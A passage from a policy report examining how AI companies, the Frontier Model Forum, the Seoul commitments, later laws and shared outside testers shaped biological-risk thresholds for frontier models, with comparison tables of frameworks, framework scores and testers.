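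Most members, but not all, supported thresholds for help to experts. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had thresholds covering help to trained scientists or state programmes, while Amazon and Google each had a single threshold covering help to less capable actors.

The lack of agreement on a threshold for experts matters more once a company's model has crossed the novice threshold, because the company can no longer use that threshold to detect added risk as its models improve. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds, but judged that it had not crossed the company's separate threshold for experts and novel weapons.

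The May brief also left open how a model's test results translate into real risk. The question was still open in September 2026, when *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduced a review of how far biosecurity tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. Companies had agreed on the threshold's wording but evidently had no common way of applying it. Their results are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, according to the research organisation GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

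### Whether the Forum recorded agreement or produced it

The Forum's choice of texts for the May brief made agreement more likely. The Forum used only its six members' frameworks, although more than a dozen developers had published one by June 2025. According to a note on the appendix, the table "only highlights thresholds where there is key consensus". The Forum also left out low risk levels and several of Meta's scenarios. The table alone does not show how much disagreement the Forum removed.

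The Forum did not apply its own filter strictly. The table includes Anthropic's threshold for state programmes and OpenAI's for experts, although the Forum reported no full consensus on these, so readers can see some of the differences.

The Forum made two small errors that make the companies' thresholds look more alike than they are. It wrote that all thresholds describe uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but Meta's scenarios in the appendix use none of these words. It also wrote that all current thresholds focus on help that enhances human capabilities, but OpenAI's critical grade, in the same appendix, includes a model that completes the work without human intervention.

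The brief came too late to have shaped the texts it summarised, but the working group started early enough that it could have influenced them. The table below compares each text in the appendix with what the company had published before the group's first known meetings.

| Member | Date of the text | Published before August 2024 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | February 2025 | No framework | New threshold |
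| Anthropic | October 2024, extended in March 2025 | A threshold for increased misuse risk that did not mention novices | Added people with basic technical backgrounds |
| Google | February 2025 | Separate levels for non-experts and experts | Replaced both with a "low-resourced actor" |
| Meta | February 2025 | No framework | New threshold |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | No framework | New threshold |
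| OpenAI | April 2025 | Grades for people with basic training and with none | Defined "novice" and added a baseline year |

The group could have influenced any of these texts, and two changes fit that explanation well. Anthropic added a reference to people with basic technical backgrounds about two months after the Forum announced the group, and OpenAI added a baseline year while the group was discussing thresholds. Both changes made the members' texts more alike.

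Google's change is evidence against the group having had a strong influence. Google already had a threshold for non-experts, so it would have had the least reason to change if the group had been steering members towards one, but it abandoned that threshold three months before the brief. Microsoft's text closely follows a scheme that OpenAI had published in 2023, so it can also be explained without the group's influence.

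Google and Anthropic did not adopt the Forum's sentence in their later revisions, but some outside researchers have used the Forum's account of safety frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from the AI governance group Oxford AIGI, cites the Forum when explaining how frameworks use thresholds to trigger assessments. Descriptions that rely on the Forum in this way do not independently confirm its account.

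The brief was therefore mainly a record of existing agreement, but the Forum hoped that agreement would grow. When it launched a series of technical reports in April 2025, it invited researchers to help with "refining and harmonizing" how companies implement their frameworks. Publishing a consensus can also put pressure on companies that leave it, because a member that dropped novice uplift altogether would now have to explain why it disagreed with a position the Forum had attributed to it.

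### Agreement about safeguards

Two months after the threshold brief, the Forum used a similar method to survey the safeguards companies use once a model needs them. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) marks whether each safeguard appears in all the members' frameworks, in some, or only as an experimental proposal. The taxonomy is more informative than the May table because it shows where the members differ.

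All six frameworks mentioned training models to refuse harmful requests and automatically monitoring users' prompts and models' answers. Only some mentioned removing dangerous material from training data, using specially trained filters, or releasing a model in stages. The Forum marked user identity checks as experimental or proposed.

The brief also defines consensus on a technique as every member's framework explicitly mentioning it. This is a low bar, because two companies can both mention monitoring while one blocks far more questions than the other. The Forum noted that the frameworks did not specify which of their general safeguards were well suited to biological risks, or how to use them for that purpose.

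### Exchanges that outsiders cannot see

The members' information-sharing agreement gives them a private way to influence one another's tests and policies. The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. During that time it also tried out some briefings, such as alerting researchers at other member companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published.

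The agreement covers capabilities related to biological weapons, among other things, and limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including designing evaluations and informing a company's "internal policies, governance frameworks, and compliance procedures".

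Suppose one member found that its new model had become much better at coaching beginners. It could warn the other five, and they could test their own models for the same ability or revise their frameworks. Outsiders would see the new test or the changed sentence but wouldn't know that a warning had prompted it.

The agreement is unlikely to explain the wording of the six thresholds. The Forum announced it on 28 March 2025, when five of the six texts were already public, and OpenAI published the sixth only 18 days later. The agreement may have had more effect on how companies have tested and guarded their models since then.

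Some evidence supports this. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. The guidance covers biology and cybersecurity and comes with datasets for testing models. The Forum had not published these materials but planned to share more about them later that year. If members adopted them, their models might start refusing similar questions even if no company changed its threshold. In May 2026, the Forum wrote that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it gave no examples that an outsider could check.

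A separate scheme covers what companies should disclose about their biological tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, recommends three levels of disclosure:

| Level | Who receives the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research question, general methods, participants' expertise, main findings, limitations |
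| Trusted networks | Government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and some contractors | Full threat models, detailed methods, interpretation of the results |
| Private | The developer and others who need the information to reduce the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

The Forum had good reason for caution, because a detailed report could help an attacker or give somebody the idea of misusing a model. Its recommendations are general, and the right level of detail can depend on the results. For example, a company might normally name the model it tested but withhold the name if the test had exposed a serious weakness it hadn't yet fixed.

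The scheme makes it hard for the public to judge whether companies apply their thresholds consistently. A company could publish how well novices performed with its model and that it rated the risk as high, but it would share its detailed reasons only with trusted networks. Rival developers belong to those networks, so they could compare their reasoning with one another. The Forum also suggests that developers might use it to share private test sets, although these normally belong to the most restricted level.

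The experts the Forum consulted did not all agree about how much companies should disclose. Some wanted more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to be able to check the claim and there is less to hide. Many also wanted companies to publish how they had enhanced a model's abilities for testing, but the Forum found too little consensus to recommend it.

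### An industry body reporting on its funders

The companies that fund the Forum and fill its board benefit if governments and the public believe the industry has agreed on a reasonable standard, particularly while lawmakers are deciding whether to impose one. The May brief does not criticise any member's threshold. An independent reviewer of the same six texts might have focused mainly on their differences.

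The Forum responds that outsiders took part. A footnote in the May brief refers to discussions with participants from academia, industry and government, and the Forum describes collaboration with external scientists as "central" to its biology work. The brief also cites research from outside the companies that raises the same concern about novices. The Forum also recorded disagreements in the reporting scheme, which counts in its favour because a body that only wanted to display unity could have left them out.

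But the May brief doesn't name the outside participants, give their number, or report whether any of them objected to the consensus. Some may have had good reasons to stay anonymous, but readers cannot tell whether the scientists helped choose the threshold or commented on one the companies had already chosen. The brief's account of what the frameworks contain is reliable enough, apart from its overstatements, because the texts are public. Its claim that the "broader AI biosafety community" shares the threshold is much harder to check.

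Each company judges for itself when its model has crossed the Forum's threshold, and strong outside support for the threshold would not change that. Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. A threshold that companies apply themselves would not meet that demand.

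The Frontier Model Forum has since used a more open process for cyber risks. When it released its scale for rating jailbreaks in November 2026, it invited public comments until 21 December and promised to revise the scale in response to relevant ones. A similar consultation on the biological threshold would let outside scientists put their objections on record.

### The biology work in 2026

According to its list of publications, the Forum published no further brief on biology for almost a year after its survey of safeguards. The unpublished guidance from the information-sharing agreement dates from this period, so some of the work was no longer public. In July 2026 the Forum issued two briefs. One covered testing models in several languages for CBRN and cyber risks, and the other, published on 31 July, covered AI agents that operate specialised biological software.

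The agents brief gives experts much more attention than the 2025 threshold did. The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of danger. AI can lower the barriers to using existing biological capabilities, which mainly affects how many people have them. It can also raise the "ceiling of harm" by helping sophisticated groups develop worse threats than they could before. Measuring novice uplift captures only the first danger, and would miss a model that raised the ceiling for a skilled team without helping beginners.

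Agents also weaken the link most companies make between novices and known threats. The Forum warns that novices might use agents to assemble or adapt biological tools for narrow tasks they could not otherwise attempt. If so, a company that tests novices only on known threats could miss part of the danger.

In the brief, the Forum also considers agents that carry out much of a biological project with little human involvement. Uplift trials work less well when the model does most of the work. Testing the model alone may not be enough, because an agent and a biological tool might together do something that neither can do alone. The Forum recommends testing them together and calls its findings preliminary. It does not propose a threshold for experts or for autonomous agents.

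## What the Seoul commitments required and what companies published

The Seoul commitments gave companies a deadline, and most of today's safety frameworks were published around that time. But the commitments don't mention biology or people with little training, so they cannot by themselves explain why companies chose a threshold for novices. All six Forum members published a threshold that the Forum counts as novice uplift, but only two of the fourteen other signatories published anything similar.

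### What the signatories promised

The sixteen original signatories agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The table paraphrases their eight numbered promises from the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

| Paragraph | What the companies agreed to do |
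|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deploying a model and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether models have breached them |
| III | Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards |
| IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold |
| V | Keep improving these methods and take account of emerging best practice |
| VI | Keep to paragraphs I to V, and assign staff and resources to the work |
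| VII | Tell the public how they are doing all this, and give trusted bodies more detail |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the framework |

Under Paragraph II, companies should set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and in line with international agreements those governments have joined. They should also explain how they decided on the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

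The pledge let each company base its threshold on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other factors, as long as somebody could assess whether a model had breached it. Either a limit on expected deaths or a test of what beginners can do with a model's help would have met this condition.

Under paragraph IV, a company may develop or deploy a model further only if the company itself judges that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The pledge has no penalty for breaking this promise.

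Paragraph IV is awkward to combine with a capability threshold. Suppose a model can guide a beginner through dangerous work, and its developer adds a filter that blocks such requests. The underlying model is as capable as before, so it is still over the threshold. The developer therefore needs a separate way to decide whether the filter has reduced the risk enough. Neither the Seoul text nor the Forum's later brief provides one.

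In Paragraph V, companies agreed to contribute to best practice and international standards as well as take account of them, which is the closest the commitments come to asking companies to converge. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), which announced the commitments, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum looked forward to working with others "to turn the commitments into practice". Ben Garfinkel, director of GovAI, expected the commitments to help shared standards develop faster. The Forum announced its group of biosafety experts three months later, and the commitments gave that work a public justification.

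Paragraph VII could have made the companies' reasoning about thresholds much easier to follow. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) suggested that companies announce before training how capable they expect a model to be and whether it will approach a threshold. They could also say how much biological sequence data they plan to train it on, and share commercially sensitive details only with governments.

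### The ministers' statement on biological weapons

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' pledge, ministers from 27 countries and a European Union representative at the AI Seoul Summit agreed to a separate document that did mention biology, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons.

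The ministers' concern about non-state actors differs from a concern about novice uplift, because a non-state actor can be a terrorist group with several trained microbiologists. The ministers probably took the category from arms control, since they cite UN Security Council Resolution 1540 in the same paragraph, and that resolution aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. A company that followed the ministers' wording would have worried about skilled groups as much as beginners.

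The word "meaningfully" is also weak evidence that governments influenced the companies. OpenAI had already used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in December 2023, so officials could have borrowed the word from a company. The word is common enough that they may not have borrowed it at all.

The ministers also planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds for severe risk, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

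The plan doesn't seem to have produced any thresholds. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* prints the companies' thresholds beside relevant official guidance from the EU's code of practice and a California law, both of which leave developers to define their own thresholds. If governments had agreed on a biological threshold in time for Paris, that would be the obvious explanation for the companies' similar texts. Without one, companies had to find their definitions elsewhere.

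### Who published a framework

Three of the sixteen companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed policies before the pledge, according to the August 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google DeepMind published its policy in the same month as the summit, so preparations for Seoul may have affected its timing.

The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds. At least six of the nine new documents dated from February 2025: those of Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft, and a draft from xAI. The deadline most likely explains this cluster. METR's totals were the same in December 2025, so the increase had stopped within weeks of the Paris summit.

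Four more organisations had joined the pledge by then, making twenty signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added names to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The four were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA, which appear in METR's later lists but not in the original. Magic had published its policy the previous summer, so it might have done so without the pledge.

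Six signatories had published nothing when METR compiled its list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories in default, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung are included. The Forum's figure of "more than a dozen" published frameworks makes sense if both companies are counted as having published one.

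The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the two defaulters with the best-known models, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had still not published a framework. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026.

### Forum members compared with other signatories

All twenty signatories made the same promises, so the text of the pledge cannot explain differences between Forum members and the other signatories.

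| | Forum members | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the pledge | 6 | 14 |
| Published a framework | 6 | 6 (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI) |
| Included capability thresholds, by METR's count | 6 | 3 (G42, Magic, xAI) |
| Set a threshold for help to people with little training | 6 | 2 (G42, Magic) |

The difference remains even without the companies that had frameworks before Seoul. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had none in May 2024, and all three later published a threshold for people with less training or skill. Two of the fourteen signatories outside the Forum published one.

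This is some of the better evidence that membership mattered, but the numbers are small, and the Forum chooses members partly for their commitment to safety. Its members also build some of the most capable models, which gives them more reason to worry about biological risk than companies with less capable models. Microsoft's text follows OpenAI's published grades so closely that Microsoft may not have needed the Forum's help.

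On the day Cohere signed the commitments, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed the industry's growing focus on misinformation, data security and bias, which he called "the most pressing concerns". Consistent with this, Cohere's later framework leaves out biological weapons. Naver and NVIDIA mention biological or CBRN risks but don't set capability thresholds for them.

xAI shows that a company could take biology seriously and still set its limit differently. It defines catastrophic misuse partly by the scale of harm, as a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of over one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. To check for biological and chemical risk, it uses a set of harmless and restricted questions that it developed with SecureBio. METR counts this as a capability threshold, but the Future of Life Institute describes it as a limit on the risk left after safeguards. A model that knew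 a great deal but reliably refused to share it could therefore pass.

xAI had originally gone further. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that its draft contained specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier it had released Grok 4, a model whose scores on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

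Signing made no visible difference among Chinese developers, though the comparison is rough. The three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, had not published a framework by November 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, had none by June 2026. Chinese companies also have domestic voluntary commitments, including one to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", and they answer to regulators with their own requirements. Either could have made a separate framework for foreign readers seem unnecessary.

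The pledge could still have helped spread the novice threshold indirectly. Only three signatories already had a safety framework that others could use as an example, so most had less than nine months from the signing in May 2024 to write their first. Two of the three existing frameworks, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, already singled out people with little training. At the signing, OpenAI's Anna Makanju spoke of broader adoption of practices "like the Preparedness Framework". A policy team short of time would naturally start from an existing text, as Microsoft seems to have done, though Amazon and Meta apparently did not.

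### How outside assessors scored the frameworks

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, published one of the first assessments on 19 February. It reported that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, and it gave six of them an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The group found risk thresholds vague across all the companies.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI used a much more detailed method, scoring the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

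The researchers grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas. Anthropic, for example, scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing and evaluating them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, an average of 34%. The table gives each company's overall score and its score for analysis and evaluation, the area that includes thresholds.

| Company | Forum member | Overall | Analysis and evaluation |
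|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | No | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | 21% |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | 16% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | No | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | No | 16% | 21% |
| Magic | No | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | No | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | No | 8% | 5% |

Forum members average 24% overall and non-members 14%. G42 is the exception among non-members, but the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write its framework. SaferAI also produced the ratings, so G42 was likely to score well.

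The scores are low partly because the standard includes practices that aviation built up over decades, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop them. But the researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. If meetings and public examples had spread best practice efficiently, more companies should have scored close to 54%. The companies agreed on the general idea of a threshold but left many of one another's better practices unused.

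A company could earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model, because Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a practice without judging its quality. The scores also don't measure whether companies keep their promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had promised to share such results. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that outsiders check whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had already agreed to commission such reviews.

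The Future of Life Institute had a panel of seven experts grade nine companies using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Alibaba and Z.ai had published no framework but each received a D-, largely because the panel took Chinese regulation into account.

The panel was especially critical of how companies had treated promises like the one in paragraph IV. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, and that some had made pausing depend on what competitors do.

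### Whether companies gave reasons and examples

On a generous reading, most of the companies with capability thresholds met the request for examples of intolerable situations. OpenAI's threshold describes a novice creating a known biological threat with a model's help, which is itself such an example. Magic's and G42's descriptions also serve as examples.

On a stricter reading, few companies did. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or explained the steps by which a model might lead to harm. They scored Meta 41% and xAI 31% for this. Meta's scenarios are more useful for biology because they describe who the attackers are and what a model would help them do. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's biological threshold isn't tied to any particular scenario.

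Companies gave fewer reasons for their thresholds than examples. Google DeepMind says it traces the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm, then sets its threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need. OpenAI and Meta list criteria for choosing which risks to cover, such as whether a harm is plausible, severe and new. These explanations help show why the frameworks include biology, but not why the threshold should depend on how much training the attacker has.

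No company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were. A reader can't tell whether a company chose a novice threshold because there are so many novices, because experts need less help, or because another company had already chosen one. This makes it harder to trace how the companies came to agree. If two companies had given the same unusual argument for a novice threshold, that would have been better evidence of a common source than similar wording.

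It's also unclear how much "trusted actors" contributed. Magic promised to develop its tests with input from relevant experts, and xAI worked with SecureBio on its questions. Both efforts concern how to test a model rather than how much risk is intolerable.

### From pledge to law

California made part of the pledge compulsory in September 2025. Its law, SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to review it at least once a year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note it is unclear what would count as a violation.

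California's SB 53 does not set the threshold. It replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Legislative staff called the new approach "very light-touch" in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Anthropic wrote in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that it supported the law partly because the law left developers flexibility. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have matching clauses on thresholds.

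Fines could even discourage companies from setting precise thresholds. It would be easier to show that a company had broken a promise to add safeguards once 20% of novices completed a certain task than a promise to add them once its model gave novices "significant" help.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show they are meeting binding duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable tiers of risk, defined at least partly by what models can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

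The rule that developers must define a tier their models have not reached could change what companies agree on. Once a model has crossed the novice threshold, its developer needs a higher one. Help to experts is an obvious candidate, but Forum members had not fully agreed on it in 2025. Google, which signed the code, had two biological thresholds in its April 2026 framework, one for severe harm and a lower one for less serious harm. If a Google model reached the upper threshold, the company would have to define another.

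These laws make it hard to tell how long the Seoul pledge kept influencing companies. Since January 2026, large developers covered by SB 53 have had to keep a public framework, whether or not they still intend to honor the 2024 pledge. Google DeepMind and Meta published new versions of their frameworks in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute connects such updates with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, and the pledge may have played no part in the updates.

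There is better evidence that the pledge had an effect earlier, because METR had counted twelve frameworks by March 2025, six months before California passed its law. But companies already had reason to expect regulation by then, since California's legislators had debated SB 1047 in 2024 and European officials were drafting the code while companies were writing their frameworks. Some companies may have published partly to prepare for these rules or to show that they were unnecessary.

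Legal obligations don't fully explain companies' decisions since then either. Meta declined to sign the EU code but has published frameworks. Mistral signed both the Seoul pledge and the code, yet had no public framework two years after Seoul. The code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral may have a biological threshold that only regulators have seen.

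## Outside testers and test sets that several companies share

Neither the Seoul pledge nor the later laws specify how a company should find out whether a model has reached its biological threshold. Companies rely on outside testers for much of that work. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited tests from one organisation, SecureBio. This is the best public evidence that they measure biological risk in similar ways. But SecureBio's best-known test came out in spring 2025, after all six Forum members had published their thresholds, so it is unlikely to explain the wording. Companies that use the same test still choose their own pass marks.

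### Which testers have worked for which companies

Contracts between companies and testers are usually confidential, so only what one side or the other chose to disclose is public. SecureBio has disclosed the most. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists the five companies above as having cited SecureBio's tests in safety frameworks or in reports on their models. It also says that SecureBio licenses tests to several developers, but doesn't name them.

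Some of the companies' own documents confirm the connection, including the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a Meta model for programming, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the start-up Reflection, which is neither a Forum member nor a Seoul signatory. Stelling and colleagues quote the relevant passage of xAI's framework, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio as one of the company's evaluators. The best evidence about the government institutes is OpenAI's response in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

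The table lists only work that a tester or a company has confirmed itself.

| Tester | Developer | Year | Connection | Kind of biological test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | By early 2026 | Companies cite its tests | Not specified by company |
| SecureBio | Meta | 2026 | Meta ran its tests | Virology troubleshooting; practical knowledge of dangerous human pathogens |
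| SecureBio | xAI | 2025 | xAI names one test and built another with SecureBio | Virology troubleshooting; harmless and restricted questions |
| SecureBio | Reflection | 2026 | Reflection ran its test | Virology troubleshooting |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | 2026 | Named evaluator | Not specified |
| US and UK government institutes | OpenAI | 2025 | Tested the o3 model | "Key risks", with biology not specified |
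| Nemesys Insights | None named | 2025 | Built a test set | Open-ended prompts about bacterial threats |
| Signature Science | None named | Undated | Offers testing to AI developers | Benchmarks and red-teaming by scientists |

Citing a test is a weaker connection to its makers than hiring them, because a company can run SecureBio's questions, for example, without anyone at SecureBio seeing the model.

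Signature Science, an American contractor, advertises its practising biologists and chemists in *National Security*. It worked with SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte on long virology tasks that Anthropic used to test Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) summarises an early experiment that RAND ran in 2024. Fifteen small groups planned an attack on paper, some with a chatbot and the web and others with the web alone. The chatbot made no significant difference. RAND did not name the models, so the experiment doesn't connect RAND to any company.

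The evidence about Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, is second-hand. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that OpenAI built a set of long-form questions about biological threats with Gryphon, and *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* mentions red-teaming by Anthropic and Gryphon. Gryphon is the tester most likely to have influenced the wording of thresholds because it started early. Models were doing well on the long-form questions by 2024, when most companies had not yet written a framework. If Gryphon described the same attacker to OpenAI and Anthropic, that could help explain why both wrote about people with basic technical training. But no public document shows what Gryphon told either company, and Anthropic adopted that description ten months after OpenAI did.

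Companies share their cheaper tests more than their most informative ones. Anthropic ran a controlled trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without Claude. Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The same report found no such trial at the six other developers it checked. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* rates such trials as the most relevant to risk but notes that nobody has standardised them. The Forum has since helped pay for a joint laboratory trial of novices.

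### How a shared tester can bring companies closer together

Testers start by assuming a particular kind of attacker. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) explain their assumption in unusual detail in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*. They argue that tests must account for people with little skill, who are more likely than capable groups to attempt an attack, gain more from a model's help, and can still do substantial harm. The companies' own frameworks mostly give no such argument for a novice threshold. A company that adopts the test also adopts its assumption about attackers, even if the company's framework describes them differently, as Google's does with "low to medium resourced actors".

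The tester then turns this picture of an attack into tasks. Ackerman and colleagues, who work at Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, used five levels: broad categories of activity, the elements of each category, the tasks within each element, the questions an attacker might ask about each task, and the prompts that put those questions to a model. They included non-biological activities, such as keeping the plan secret. If OpenAI and Amazon both ran this set of tasks, they would measure the same stages of an attack, even though Amazon's threshold includes deployment and OpenAI's doesn't.

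To interpret a model's score, testers need people's results for comparison. Comparing the model with experts shows whether it knows things that usually take years to learn. But the companies' thresholds concern novices, so a company that relies on this comparison has to assume that a model that can solve an expert's problems can also coach a novice through them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a 2026 experiment that supports part of this assumption. The 57 novices in it were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks when they had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but they did no laboratory work.

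Finally, the tester reports the result, and each company compares it with its own threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, recommends stating which threat each test relates to. Its sample text describes a small group trying to make a known dangerous agent, whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. A report in this form is easy to compare with Anthropic's threshold, which also uses an undergraduate science degree as its example, or with OpenAI's, which refers to novices and known threats.

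The companies' language probably influenced the testers at least as much as the testers influenced the companies, so the resemblance doesn't show that the idea came from testers. Anthropic had written about people with basic technical backgrounds ten months before the standard appeared, and the standard suggests that companies reuse the threat descriptions in their frameworks.

The outside tests one company uses can also cover different kinds of attackers. xAI's framework names the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, alongside SecureBio's virology test. Ackerman and colleagues think WMDP is better suited to assessing sophisticated threats than simple ones. If so, a high score on it is stronger evidence that a model could help skilled groups than that it could help beginners.

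### The Virology Capabilities Test

The AI Safety Fund paid for two biological test sets meant for several companies. The fund dates from late 2023, and its backers include Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, partly for biosafety tests, and a second round in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11. According to the Forum, an outside body, the Meridian Institute, managed the money at first, and the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close. Developers therefore helped pay for tests of their own models, though they did not run the fund in its early years.

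The better known of the two is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. It covers practical knowledge that scientists usually learn from colleagues. Each question presents an experiment, often with a photograph or microscope image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped write the 322 questions. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test leaves out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

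Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 outscored 94% of the experts when it answered the same questions from each expert's field.

The experts' low average partly reflects how hard the test is, but it also depends on the test conditions. The experts worked alone, whereas people in real laboratories solve problems together. *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, published by the funder Open Philanthropy, describes a $37,000 grant it recommended in March 2025 for SecureBio to test groups of experts. If groups do much better than individuals, the finding that models do "better than experts" would be weaker than it sounds.

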